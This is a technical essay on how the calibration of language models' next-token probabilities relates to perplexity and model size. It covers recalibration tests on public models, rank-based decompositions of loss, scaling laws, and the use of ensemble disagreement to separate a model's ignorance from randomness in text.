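Gopalan and Hu (2025) prove in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that treating a forecast's probabilities as true is the best policy for every decision if and only if the forecast is calibrated.

### What recalibration can repair

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes forecasting as two tasks. A forecaster sorts days into bins, then labels each bin with a probability of rain, which is the forecast for every day in it. Calibration error comes from wrong labels, and missing information comes from bins that mix different kinds of days. If it rained on 40 percent of the days in the 70 percent bin, changing the label to 40 percent corrects the calibration error without moving any day to another bin.

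Recalibration replaces each prediction q with a corrected distribution g(q), which depends only on the stated probabilities and not on the context. The ideal correction is c(q), which lowers log loss by exactly the calibration error. In the example, it changes the overconfident model's 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.9 and 0.1, and the loss falls from 0.470 to 0.325. It leaves the constant model's 0.5 unchanged because that prediction is already calibrated. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that no correction of this kind can reduce missing information.

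Researchers don't know c(q), so they fit a correction on some of the text and measure on the rest how much the loss falls. The fall is the recalibration gain. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues relate it to calibration error:

recalibration gain = calibration error − mean KL(c(q)‖g(q))

The last term is the error that remains after the fitted correction. It can't be negative, so apart from sampling noise, the measured gain is a lower bound on the calibration error. A large gain shows that a model is miscalibrated, but a small one may mean either that the model is well calibrated or that the correction was poor.

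Corrections are often poor when data is scarce. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado fitted corrections to two models trained on German Credit, a small dataset of loan applicants. The correction lowered the test log loss of a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.55 but raised that of a random forest from 0.52 to 0.63. Calibration error can't be negative, so the rise reflects a badly fitted correction.

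Foster and Hart doubt that good calibration is strong evidence of expertise. They cite a 1998 result that a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can follow a procedure that guarantees calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. They recommend judging experts by a total score, which also rewards sorting rainy days from dry ones. Their argument supports using perplexity to measure skill, but someone who wants to know whether to trust a stated probability of 70 percent still has to check calibration separately.

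### When every context gets its own prediction

The exact split is sensitive to tiny changes in a model's predictions, which matters for real language models. Suppose the constant model changes very slightly and gives "yes" a probability of 0.501 after A and 0.499 after B. Its loss barely changes, from 0.693 to 0.692. But A and B now fall into different groups, which moves the entire reducible loss from one part to the other. Missing information drops from 0.368 to zero, and calibration error rises from zero to 0.366.

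Gopalan and Hu describe the same jump in expected calibration error. In their example, one case always turns out "yes" and the other always "no". A forecaster who gives both a probability of 0.5 has an error of 0, but moving the two forecasts slightly apart raises the error to almost 0.5. Sorting the forecasts into equal bins doesn't solve the problem, because the error then depends on the number of bins. With an even number, a boundary at 0.5 separates the two forecasts and the error is large, while with an odd number both forecasts land in the middle bin and the error disappears.

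Language models are usually close to this situation. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different contexts almost never give a standard transformer the same internal state at the last token, from which it computes its next-token probabilities. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two contexts with the same state. Two contexts will therefore rarely get exactly the same probabilities. If nearly every group contains a single context, c(q) is the true distribution after that context, and the formula counts almost all reducible loss as calibration error.

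That result would be correct but useless. An unlimited correction could identify the context from tiny differences in the model's probabilities and replace them with the true distribution. This would make it a better language model rather than a repair of the old one's confidence. In practice, researchers therefore allow only simple corrections, such as making all predictions more or less confident by a common factor. They treat the loss these corrections remove as calibration error and the rest as missing information. Gopalan and Hu discuss a related remedy, smooth calibration error, which ignores differences that appear only when nearly identical forecasts are treated as unrelated. By that measure, the model with 0.501 and 0.499 is almost perfectly calibrated.

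Calibration error and missing information always sum to the reducible loss, but the split between them depends somewhat on which corrections are allowed. Comparisons between small and large models therefore need to use the same type of correction for both.

### Accuracy, confidence and curves of equal perplexity

Veličković and colleagues approach the problem through accuracy. In their two-option case, a model with accuracy a and constant confidence k gives the correct option a probability of k in a share a of cases and 1 − k in the rest:

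log-perplexity = −a ln k − (1 − a) ln(1 − k)

Log-perplexity is another name for log loss. If the model has the same accuracy, a, whichever option it picks, this loss is the entropy of an a to 1 − a split plus the calibration error, which is the divergence between accuracy and confidence.

Of the two models compared earlier, the less accurate one (accuracy 0.80, confidence 0.80) has a log loss of 0.500 and no calibration error. The more accurate one (accuracy 0.85, confidence 0.99) has a log loss of 0.699, of which 0.277 is calibration error. Correcting its confidence to 0.85 would reduce its loss to 0.423, lower than the other model's.

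Setting the log-perplexity of two models equal and solving for accuracy shows how accurate a model must be at any confidence to match a given loss L:

a = (L + ln(1 − k)) / (ln(1 − k) − ln k)

Plotting this accuracy against confidence gives a curve of equal perplexity. These are points on the curve for L = 0.500:

| Confidence | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.830 |
| 0.80 | 0.800 |
| 0.90 | 0.820 |
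| 0.95 | 0.847 |
| 0.99 | 0.893 |
| 0.999 | 0.928 |

The calibrated model is at the lowest point on the curve. A model whose confidence is higher or lower than its accuracy must be right more often to reach the same perplexity. As confidence approaches 1, the required accuracy also approaches 1.

Veličković and colleagues also find regions where perplexity improves even as accuracy falls. A model with 0.90 accuracy and 0.60 confidence has a log loss of 0.551. If its confidence rises to 0.85 while its accuracy drops to 0.80, the loss falls to 0.509. The model has lost nearly all of its calibration error but makes twice as many mistakes.

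The assumptions are strong because a language model chooses among thousands of tokens, and its confidence varies from one token to the next. Veličković and colleagues note that for many real results no single confidence fits both the measured accuracy and perplexity. To see how often the two measures disagree in practice, they trained a small transformer to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps and scored each copy on new strings.

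On strings of the lengths used in training (up to 16 bits), copies with lower log-perplexity were nearly always more accurate (correlation −0.94). On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities because it was confident even when it was wrong. This suggests that perplexity and accuracy conflict mainly on data unlike the training data. However, the task is artificial and each string has only one correct answer, so the experiment can't show how common such conflicts are in ordinary text.

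Their other result concerns a transformer that can confidently copy a particular string of bits at any length. If the string is very long, changing one bit barely affects the model's output, so the model reproduces the original string and gets the changed bit wrong. The loss from that error is limited and is averaged over the whole text. If the model gave the changed bit a probability of 0.001, the loss on that bit is 6.9 nats, which adds only 0.007 to the average over 1,000 bits. The proof shows that log-perplexity on the wrongly copied string can come arbitrarily close to zero. A confident mistake may therefore barely raise the perplexity of a long text, even when it is the only thing that matters to the user.

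### What a fall in perplexity allows one to infer

A fall in perplexity does not by itself show which part fell, but it does limit how much better calibration can explain. For two models that read the same contexts and predict the same text, the irreducible loss is identical, so:

fall in log loss = fall in calibration error + fall in missing information

Calibration error can't go below zero, so a larger model can reduce it by at most the smaller model's calibration error. Any further fall in log loss must come from a reduction in missing information. Log loss on Penn Treebank fell by 0.61 nats per word between the smallest and the largest GPT-2. Better calibration could explain all of that only if the smallest model's calibration error was at least 0.61 nats per word. If it was 0.05, missing information fell by at least 0.56 nats per word.

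## Calibration of next-token probabilities from small models to large ones

Calibration error is small even in very small models when the test text resembles the training text, so better calibration can explain little of the fall in log loss. This is expected on theoretical grounds, and tests on 45 public models support it.

### Why training on log loss tends to calibrate

Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time when its top guess has a probability of 0.8. Changing the 0.8 to 0.7 in those cases would lower the log loss. A network's last layers could easily make this correction, and training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, so a large error of this kind should disappear by the end of training.

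Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, turned this reasoning into a theorem about yes-or-no predictions. The theorem relates a model's calibration to its post-processing gap, which is the largest fall in expected loss that a simple correction could achieve. If f is the model's stated probability of "yes", the correction adds an amount η(f) that depends only on f. The function η must be 1-Lipschitz, which means, for example, that the corrections to predictions of 0.70 and 0.71 can't differ by more than 0.01.

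The theorem measures calibration by the smooth calibration error, the measure that Gopalan and Hu discuss for nearly identical forecasts. It is the largest value that the following average can take over all gently varying functions η with values between −1 and 1:

average of (y − f) × η(f)

If "yes" is too common at some levels of f and too rare at others, some η will match the pattern and make the average large. The error is zero if and only if the model is perfectly calibrated. For squared loss, the theorem is:

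(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

Adding η(f) to the predictions changes the squared loss by −2 × the average of (y − f)η(f), plus the average of η(f)². The first term lowers the loss by at most twice the smooth calibration error, and the second never lowers it, which proves the upper bound. For the lower bound, let η be the function that maximizes the average of (y − f)η(f), and let β be that maximum. Adding β × η(f) to each prediction then lowers the loss by at least 2β² − β² = β².

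For log loss, the corrections apply to the log-odds, ln(f / (1 − f)), because a network computes its output on that scale before converting it to a probability. Let s be the smooth calibration error on the log-odds scale, which is never smaller than the ordinary one. Then:

2s² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 4s

The overconfident model in the earlier two-context example gave probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 where the true ones were 0.9 and 0.1. Its s is 0.09, so by the theorem, the gap is between 0.016 and 0.36 nats. The actual gap is 0.144 nats, which is the model's entire calibration error. If no gentle correction can lower a model's log loss by more than 0.0002 nats, its s is at most 0.01.

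The theorem does not prove that training closes the gap, but Błasiok and colleagues give informal reasons to expect it. If an extra layer would clearly improve a leading model, its developers would probably have added one. Gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step, may also find such easy improvements without an extra layer, though they call this speculative. They prove a bound for an idealized kind of training that minimizes squared loss plus λ times the network's complexity. If a gentle correction adds at most 1 to the complexity, the smooth calibration error after training is at most √λ.

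The model must also be able to represent the correction. Logistic regression, which fits a single S-shaped curve, often can't. In one of their examples, x is spread evenly from −3 to 1 when the answer is "no" and from −1 to 3 when it is "yes", and the two answers are equally common. The true probability of "yes" is 0 below −1, 0.5 from −1 to 1, and 1 above 1. An S-shaped curve can't stay flat in the middle, so the fitted model gives many cases between −1 and 1 probabilities well above or below 0.5. Its log loss is lower than that of a model that always predicts 0.5, but only the constant model is calibrated.

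### Small models, half-trained models and new kinds of data

By this argument, small models should also be well calibrated, even if their predictions are far from the true probabilities. A small network may miss most of the information in the context, but it needs few parameters to adjust its own confidence. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves a related result, that minimizing the loss over neural networks of a given size leads to multicalibration, which is calibration within many subgroups as well as overall.

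The same should hold for a model partway through training. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) followed a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters from its first few hundred training steps to its last. Accuracy and calibration improved quickly at the start. After that, accuracy kept rising while expected calibration error (ECE) stayed low, so the model did most of its learning after it was already well calibrated.

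The argument applies only to data like the training data, because training lowers the loss on that data alone. The image classifiers that Guo and colleagues found overconfident in 2017 are the best-known exception. Developers had trained them on small datasets until they fitted the training images almost perfectly. Lowering their confidence would have reduced the loss on new images but raised the training loss. The much smaller networks of the 2000s had been well calibrated, so overconfidence looked like a result of greater size. Błasiok and colleagues attribute it instead to the difference between training loss and test loss. That difference is small for many large language models because they train on their huge text only once, so nearly every passage is new when they reach it.

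### Recalibration tests on 45 models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested the calibration of 45 public base models, with 7 million to 73 billion parameters. Ten were Pythia models, eleven DataDecide, thirteen Qwen and eleven Delphi. The test text was 96 passages from their sample of August 2026 web pages, which gave about 90,000 next-token predictions per model. They fitted four kinds of correction to each model's stated probabilities:

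| Correction | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Top-token | Raises or lowers the probability of the top guess, using a rule with two adjustable numbers, and rescales all other tokens in proportion |
| Temperature | Makes every prediction sharper or flatter by one common factor |
| Vector | Gives each token in the vocabulary its own scale and offset |
| Neural network | Adjusts the whole list of probabilities with a small network of 32 internal units |

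The temperature rule replaces each probability q with a number proportional to q^(1/T). A T above 1 makes predictions less confident, and a T below 1 makes them more confident. The top-token rule replaces the log-odds of the top token with a × log-odds + b. It can't correct errors in how the model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens.

The researchers fitted the correction for each half of the 96 passages without using that half. Because the vector and network rules have many parameters, the researchers used 92 extra passages to fit them. They used some of the fitting passages to choose how strongly to restrain these corrections, or whether to leave the predictions unchanged.

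The table shows the recalibration gains, in millibits (thousandths of a bit) per byte, for the smallest and largest models in four families and for one mid-sized Pythia model. A negative gain means that recalibration made the loss slightly worse on the scoring text.

| Model | Top-token | Temperature | Vector | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million | 0.226 | −0.001 | 2.192 | 1.975 |
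| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.131 | 0.082 | 0.699 | 0.354 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.310 | 0.263 | 0.784 | 0.570 |
| DataDecide C4, 7 million | 0.040 | −0.013 | 2.311 | 3.594 |
| DataDecide C4, 1.3 billion | 0.051 | 0.042 | 1.182 | 0.541 |
| Delphi, 447 million | 0.133 | 0.038 | 2.972 | 2.123 |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | −0.019 | −0.002 | 0.864 | 0.409 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.174 | 0.080 | 0.233 | 0.198 |
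| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.124 | 0.116 |

All of these gains are tiny, and no correction lowered the log loss of any of the 45 models by as much as 0.34 percent. In each family in the table, the largest model has a lower network gain than the smallest, which suggests that calibration improves somewhat with size.

The improvement is not steady. Pythia's top-token gain is largest at 12 billion parameters, but is still only 0.044 percent of the log loss. The network gain also rises between 2.8 and 12 billion parameters, but the uncertainty ranges overlap (0.23 to 0.48 and 0.39 to 0.76), so this rise may be noise.

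Temperature scaling does nothing for the smallest Pythia, so its overall confidence was about right. Its gains of about 2 millibits from the vector and network rules come from correcting finer errors, such as giving particular tokens slightly too much or too little probability. These finer errors are smaller in the largest Pythia, but its overall confidence is slightly off, since temperature scaling alone achieves nearly half of the network rule's gain.

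### How much of the fall in loss comes from calibration

The smallest Pythia has a log loss of about 1,284 millibits per byte on these passages, and the largest about 705, a fall of about 580. The network gain falls from 1.975 to 0.570, or by about 1.4. If the gains captured all of the calibration error, better calibration would account for 1.4 of the 580 millibits, which is 0.24 percent. The rest would be a fall in missing information. The same calculation for other families gives similarly small shares:

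| Family | Sizes compared | Fall in log loss | Fall in network gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million and 12 billion | about 580 | 1.41 | 0.24% |
| DataDecide C4 | 7 million and 1.3 billion | about 800 | 3.05 | 0.38% |
| Delphi | 447 million and 9.7 billion | about 316 | 1.71 | 0.54% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 and 7 billion | about 160 | 0.09 | 0.05% |

However, these gains are only lower bounds on calibration error, because a correction may fit badly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had this problem in an earlier test, which used a correcting network of 256 units on seven Pythia models. The network raised the loss of the models with 31 and 70 million parameters by about 240 millibits per byte, probably because it had too little text to learn from. When they used separate validation text to decide whether to apply the network, they left the predictions of five of the seven models unchanged.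 The gain for those five was therefore exactly zero, although the later, more restrained network revealed calibration errors in all of them.

The true share could therefore be larger than 0.24 percent. But for better calibration to explain even a tenth of Pythia's fall in loss, the smallest model's calibration error would have to be at least 58 millibits per byte, about thirty times the gain from the network correction. Only an unlimited correction, which would amount to a better language model, would be guaranteed to detect an error that large.

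Ravanbakhsh and colleagues ran a more demanding test on small models they trained themselves. These models predict one byte at a time, so they choose among only 256 options, which makes a flexible correction easier to fit. The test text was also much longer, at over two million bytes. Individual models with 0.79 million parameters had network gains of 7 to 9 millibits per byte, while those with 170 million parameters had gains of less than 0.4.

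They also combined the predictions of several byte models of the same size. With the least training at each size, the gain from correcting these combined predictions fell from 9.0 to 0.4 millibits, while their reducible loss fell from about 1,350 to about 520 millibits. Better calibration accounts for about 1 percent of the fall in loss. This share is larger than in the public models, possibly because the correction could detect more of the error. Nearly all of the improvement still comes from a reduction in missing information.

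### Expected calibration error by model size

ECE shows the same small errors in a more familiar unit. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report it for the 23 Pythia and Qwen models, using 15 bins:

| Family | Number of models | Lowest and highest ECE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 10 | 0.44 and 1.64 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.57 and 1.33 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 0.63 and 0.91 |

On average, the confidence of these models differs from their accuracy by roughly half a point to a point and a half. In the Qwen2.5 family, ECE falls by 0.76 points from the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the worst calibrated of the seven, to the 72-billion-parameter model, the best calibrated. This fall has an uncertainty range of 0.40 to 0.95 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. Most of it, 0.69 points, comes before 14 billion parameters, with no clear change after that. For Qwen3, ECE falls by 0.25 points from 0.6 to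 14 billion parameters, with an uncertainty range that includes zero.

A fall in ECE from 1.33 to 0.57 sounds large, but it has almost no effect on log loss. For a small gap between confidence and accuracy, the cost in nats is approximately:

gap² / (2 × accuracy × (1 − accuracy))

The loss added by miscalibration depends on the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so small gaps add very little. At an accuracy of 50 percent, a gap of 1.33 points adds about 0.00035 nats per token and a gap of 0.57 points about 0.00006. The added loss is higher if the same average gap comes from a few predictions with large gaps, and ECE measures only the top guess. Still, these small amounts explain how calibration error can fall by a sizable percentage while contributing almost nothing to the fall in perplexity.

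Older models show a similar pattern. Liu, Škrjanec and Demberg (2023), in *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times*, measured the ECE of the four GPT-2 models on three collections of English text. Because many tokens have extremely low probabilities, they sorted predictions into bins by the logarithm of the probability. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Dundee | Natural Stories | Brown |
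|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 1.59 | 1.91 | 1.69 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1.74 | 1.80 | 2.27 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.55 | 1.70 | 1.58 |
| GPT-2, largest | 1.29 | 1.56 | 1.56 |

The largest model is better calibrated than the smallest on all three collections, by 0.13 to 0.35 points, but the medium model is the worst on Dundee and Brown. Liu and colleagues also computed a version of ECE that checks the probability of every token in the vocabulary, not just the top guess. It also fell from the smallest model to the largest on all three collections, with one small rise at the medium size on Dundee.

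These calibration errors are far too small to explain GPT-2's results on Penn Treebank, where log loss fell by 0.61 nats per word from the smallest model to the largest. At an accuracy of 50 percent, the smallest model's worst ECE, 1.91 points, would add about 0.0007 nats per token to its log loss. The comparison is rough because the texts differ and Penn Treebank's unusual format may harm calibration.

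Zhu and colleagues compared all eight Pythia sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, Pythia's training data. At a random position in each passage, they checked whether the model's top guess was the actual next token. ECE was below 10 percentage points at every size and differed little between the smallest and largest models. Size mattered more when they tested only the first token of the names of people, places and other entities in Wikipedia text. Such tokens are a small part of ordinary text, so a low ECE over all tokens may hide larger errors on the factual ones.

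A model that is well calibrated on single tokens may not be well calibrated on whole answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found no improvement with scale in base models' calibration on whole answers.

### A split by token rank

The strongest evidence that scale improves only data fit comes from *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, by a team at Tsinghua University. The team argues that larger models are better at ranking the correct token above the others, but that the parts of the loss that depend on the probabilities themselves do not improve.

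Their split starts from the rank of the token that actually came next. If the model gave four other tokens a higher probability, the rank error e is 4, and if the correct token was the top guess, e is 0. Let p_e be the share of tokens with rank error e. Within each group of tokens with the same e, take the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct token, and call it Q_e. Let C be the sum of all the Q_e, and let q_e = Q_e / C. The log loss is then exactly:

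log loss = −Σ p_e ln p_e + Σ p_e ln(p_e / q_e) − ln C

The first term, error-entropy, is low when the correct token nearly always ranks at or near the top. The second, self-alignment, is the divergence between how often the correct token falls at each rank and the typical probability at that rank. The confidence term, ln C, has a minus sign, so a higher value lowers the loss.

The team computed the terms for 32 models on samples of Wikipedia, C4 and computer code from GitHub, with 0.4 to 1.1 million tokens each. For each term, they fitted a straight line to its logarithm against the logarithm of model size. The table shows R², the share of the variation that the line explains:

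| Models | Text | Log loss | Error-entropy | Self-alignment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | Wikipedia | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| All 32 | C4 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| All 32 | GitHub | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Qwen | Wikipedia | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Pythia | C4 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 | C4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.94 |

Across all 32 models, error-entropy fits a straight line slightly better than log loss does, while the other two terms barely fit one. Self-alignment tends to rise, and so worsen, with model size. If those other two terms measured calibration, larger models would have a lower log loss without more reliable probabilities.

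Part of this contrast comes from mixing model families, whose different training data and tokenizers can hide a trend with size. Within single families, the confidence term often follows a line quite well, with an R² of 0.84 for Pythia and 0.94 for GPT-2 on C4. Self-alignment also follows a line quite well for Qwen on all three texts.

### Whether the rank terms measure calibration

A small calculation shows that self-alignment and the confidence term do not measure calibration. Suppose text has two equally common contexts and each has two possible next tokens. A model gives its top guess a probability of 0.9 in one context and 0.6 in the other. Consider two cases:

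| | Calibrated case | Miscalibrated case |
|---|---|---|
| How often the 0.9 guess is right | 90% | 83% |
| How often the 0.6 guess is right | 60% | 67% |
| Calibration error (nats) | 0 | 0.017 |
| Self-alignment (nats) | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| Confidence term (nats) | 0.066 | 0.001 |

In the calibrated case, the correct token is the top guess 75 percent of the time. The geometric means are 0.765 for rank error 0 and 0.303 for rank error 1. Their sum is 1.068, and its logarithm is 0.066. The confidence term is above zero because the model is more confident in the easier context. Error-entropy can't reflect this because the ranks alone don't show which context is easier, so the other two terms account for it.

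In the miscalibrated case, the model is overconfident in one context and underconfident in the other, with an ECE of 7 percentage points. Yet the geometric means are 0.751 and 0.250, almost exactly the shares of the two ranks, so both terms are close to zero. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore have larger terms than a badly calibrated one. Neither the lack of a trend in these terms across 32 models nor the rise in self-alignment is evidence about calibration.

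Error-entropy is easier to interpret because it depends only on how a model ranks the tokens, so scaling the model's confidence by a common factor doesn't change it. Its steady fall is good evidence that larger models gain information about the next token, which agrees with the recalibration tests. But better ranking also improves one kind of uncertainty, since a larger model that ranks the correct token first when a smaller one ranked it fifth has usually used something in the context that the smaller one missed.

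It is also doubtful that log loss only appears to follow a scaling law because error-entropy does. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) studied the rank of the correct token across models of different sizes and described its distribution with a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). It used this curve to derive predictions for both log loss and a measure based only on rank. The two fell with model size at nearly the same rate, which fits the view that ranks and probabilities improve together.

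### Whether the scaling law for loss fails at large sizes

*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* uses its decomposition of log loss to explain why the loss falls more slowly than expected in very large models. Error-entropy makes up nearly 90 percent of the loss in small models, but its share shrinks as models grow. On this account, the law breaks down because the terms that do not scale come to dominate the loss. If so, further growth would help less and less, since size can't improve those terms.

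A simpler explanation is the irreducible loss. The team fitted straight lines to the logarithm of the whole loss, and such a line has no lower limit except zero. With an irreducible part, the loss has to level off even if the scaling law holds perfectly. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues shows the effect, here with unlimited training data:

| Parameters | Size term (nats) | Total log loss (nats) | Fall in total from the previous row |
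|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.774 | 2.464 | |
| 1 billion | 0.354 | 2.044 | 17.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.162 | 1.852 | 9.4% |
| 100 billion | 0.074 | 1.764 | 4.7% |
| 1 trillion | 0.034 | 1.724 | 2.3% |

The size term shrinks by 54 percent in every row, but the total falls by less each time. The Tsinghua team knows that researchers add a constant to the formula, but it treats the constant as an ad hoc correction for this slowdown. It cites reports that the decline in loss slows even more than the formula predicts with the constant included.

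*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) supports keeping the constant for irreducible loss. It fitted the losses of six Pythia models with and without the constant. Leaving it out changed the exponent by a factor of nearly two and made the mean squared error of the fit almost ten times as large. The paper concludes that loss should follow a curve on a log-log plot, not a straight line.

The law has also passed a direct test. marin-community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a description of one of the Delphi models, reports that the developers fitted a scaling law to smaller Delphi models and registered in advance a prediction of the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. The prediction was within 0.2 percent of the actual loss, although the larger model took 300 times as much computation as the runs used to make the prediction. This result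 is hard to reconcile with a general breakdown of the law, at least up to that size.

Loss does sometimes fall more slowly with scale than the usual scaling law predicts. *InfoLaw* (2026) studied training sets that mix text of different quality and repeat some of it. On these sets, the usual law predicted too low a loss for runs with a lot of computation. A law that accounts for quality and repetition, fitted to models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, remained accurate up to 7 billion. In these experiments the training data caused the slowdown, and nothing in the results suggests that calibration worsens.

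The irreducible loss is hard to estimate from small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) fitted scaling laws to separate samples of 128 training runs each, with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed well near those sizes but diverged far beyond them, because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely. Any estimate of a large model's remaining reducible loss is therefore uncertain. This problem doesn't affect the shares calculated from the recalibration tests on public models, because the irreducible loss cancels out.

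## Whether a larger model can tell its own ignorance from randomness in the text

A calibrated model with lower perplexity has less epistemic uncertainty on average, but its probabilities do not show how much of its remaining uncertainty comes from ignorance and how much from randomness in the text. To separate the two, researchers compare the predictions of several models, or use a large model to assess a small one's uncertainty.

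### Reducible loss as epistemic uncertainty

A calibrated model's reducible loss comes entirely from missing information that a model with more data or capacity could use, so all of it is epistemic. Real models are nearly calibrated, since the recalibration tests found very little calibration error. Unless those tests missed a large error, a larger model with lower perplexity on the same text has less epistemic uncertainty.

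### Two contexts with the same entropy

This result concerns the average over a whole text. For a single prediction, the obvious measure of uncertainty is entropy, which mixes epistemic uncertainty, the part a model could remove by learning more, with aleatoric uncertainty, the part due to randomness in the text. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* uses the prompt "Vänern is the largest lake in" as an example of epistemic uncertainty, since the answer is Sweden. If a small model gives "Sweden" and "Finland" a probability of 0.5 each, and also gives "heads" and "tails" 0.5 each after "The coin came up", the entropy is the same for both prompts.

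Both predictions have an entropy of 0.693 nats. The model can even be calibrated on both, if "Sweden" is correct in half of the contexts where it makes the first prediction. But the true distribution after the coin prompt is also 50/50, so the reducible loss there is zero. The true distribution after the lake prompt has no randomness, so all 0.693 nats are reducible. Further training could bring the loss on the lake prompt close to zero but would not change the loss on the coin prompt.

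### How an ensemble measures disagreement

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. In the simplest kind, the members differ only in their random seed, which determines the starting values of the parameters and often the order of the training text. All members should learn that a coin is equally likely to land on either side, but if none has properly learned where Vänern is, their guesses may differ because they depend partly on the seed.

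Pooling combines the members' predictions into one. Arithmetic pooling averages the probabilities, while geometric pooling averages their logarithms and rescales the results to add up to 1. Ensemble spread is the loss that pooling saves:

spread = average log loss of the members − log loss of the pool

Suppose one member gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2, with the rest on "Finland". Geometric pooling gives √(0.9 × 0.2) = 0.424 for "Sweden" and √(0.1 × 0.8) = 0.283 for "Finland", which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4. If "Sweden" is correct, the members' losses are 0.105 and 1.609 nats, which average 0.857. The pool's loss is 0.511, so the spread is 0.347.

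The spread would also be 0.347 if the answer were Finland. With geometric pooling, the spread equals the average divergence from the pool to its members, which depends only on their predictions, so researchers can compute it for a single context without knowing the correct answer. With arithmetic pooling, the reduction in loss depends on the answer. It would be 0.260 nats if the answer were Sweden and 0.464 if it were Finland.

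Subtracting the irreducible loss from both the members' loss and the pool's gives:

average reducible loss of the members = spread + reducible loss of the pool

The last term is the error that remains after pooling. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the spread the visible part of epistemic uncertainty and the remaining error the invisible part. The invisible part includes everything the members fail to learn for the same reason, such as too few parameters or a gap in the training text they share. Three cases show the difference (in nats):

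| Case | Members' probability for the first option | Irreducible loss | Members' reducible loss | Spread | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lake, members disagree | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.857 | 0.347 | 0.511 |
| Lake, members agree | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The first and last rows have identical predictions, so no calculation on them could distinguish the coin from the lake. A large spread among the members is evidence of ignorance, but a small spread may mean either that they have learned all there is to learn or that they all lack the same knowledge.

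### Disagreement and shared error in larger models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the spread of 72 ensembles of public models on their web text from August 2026. The models had between 7 million and 671 billion parameters. In 28 ensembles, the members differed only by seed. The others combined different releases, training recipes or, in 17 cases, models that differed more, such as a Qwen2.5 model and a Qwen3 model of similar size. The researchers also used their own byte-level models. Because small ensembles show less disagreement than large ones, they multiplied each spread by S/(S − 1), where S is the number of members.

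Spread shrank slowly with model size N, in proportion to N^−γ, with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20. The shared error shrank faster in every family:

| Family | Spread exponent | Fall in spread per tenfold increase in size | Shared-error exponent | Fall in shared error per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.200 | 37% | 0.285 | 48% |
| DataDecide C4 | 0.162 | 31% | 0.240 | 43% |
| DataDecide Dolma | 0.152 | 30% | 0.256 | 45% |
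| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 pairs | 0.118 | 24% | 0.276 | 47% |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 37% | 0.326 | 53% |
| Byte-level models | 0.082 | 17% | 0.170 | 32% |

The Pythia exponent is sensitive to the choice of models. It falls from 0.200 to 0.138 when the fit includes the two smallest sizes.

Disagreement accounts for a growing share of the remaining epistemic uncertainty because the shared error falls faster. In the Delphi family, disagreement fell by 48 percent between 447 million and 9.7 billion parameters, from 0.031 to 0.016 nats per byte. With an irreducible loss of 0.317 nats per byte, the members' reducible loss fell by 63 percent, from 0.348 to 0.129. Disagreement therefore rose from 9 to 13 percent of the reducible loss.

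The spread of the largest Delphi models is still only an eighth of their epistemic uncertainty. Extending the fitted curves to a trillion parameters gives visible shares of 13 to 33 percent, depending on the family. These projections are unreliable because two descriptions fit the data about equally well. In one, the shared error follows a power law and the visible share stays below 100 percent. In the other, the total reducible loss follows a power law and the visible share would eventually pass 100 percent, which is impossible.

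Spread also depends on how the ensemble is made. Training several large models from scratch takes a lot of compute, so people often train one model and split it into several copies late in training. The researchers split byte-level models at four points in training. Copies from the latest split, after 62.5 percent of training, kept only 25 to 38 percent of the spread of independent models. A curve fitted to the four split points predicts that copies lose about 63 percent of the spread if they share the first half of training and, extrapolating beyond the measured range, about 82 percent if they share the first 90 percent. LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones, reduced spread by a further factor of two to four compared with late copies trained in full. A small spread from such an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that a model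 has little left to learn.

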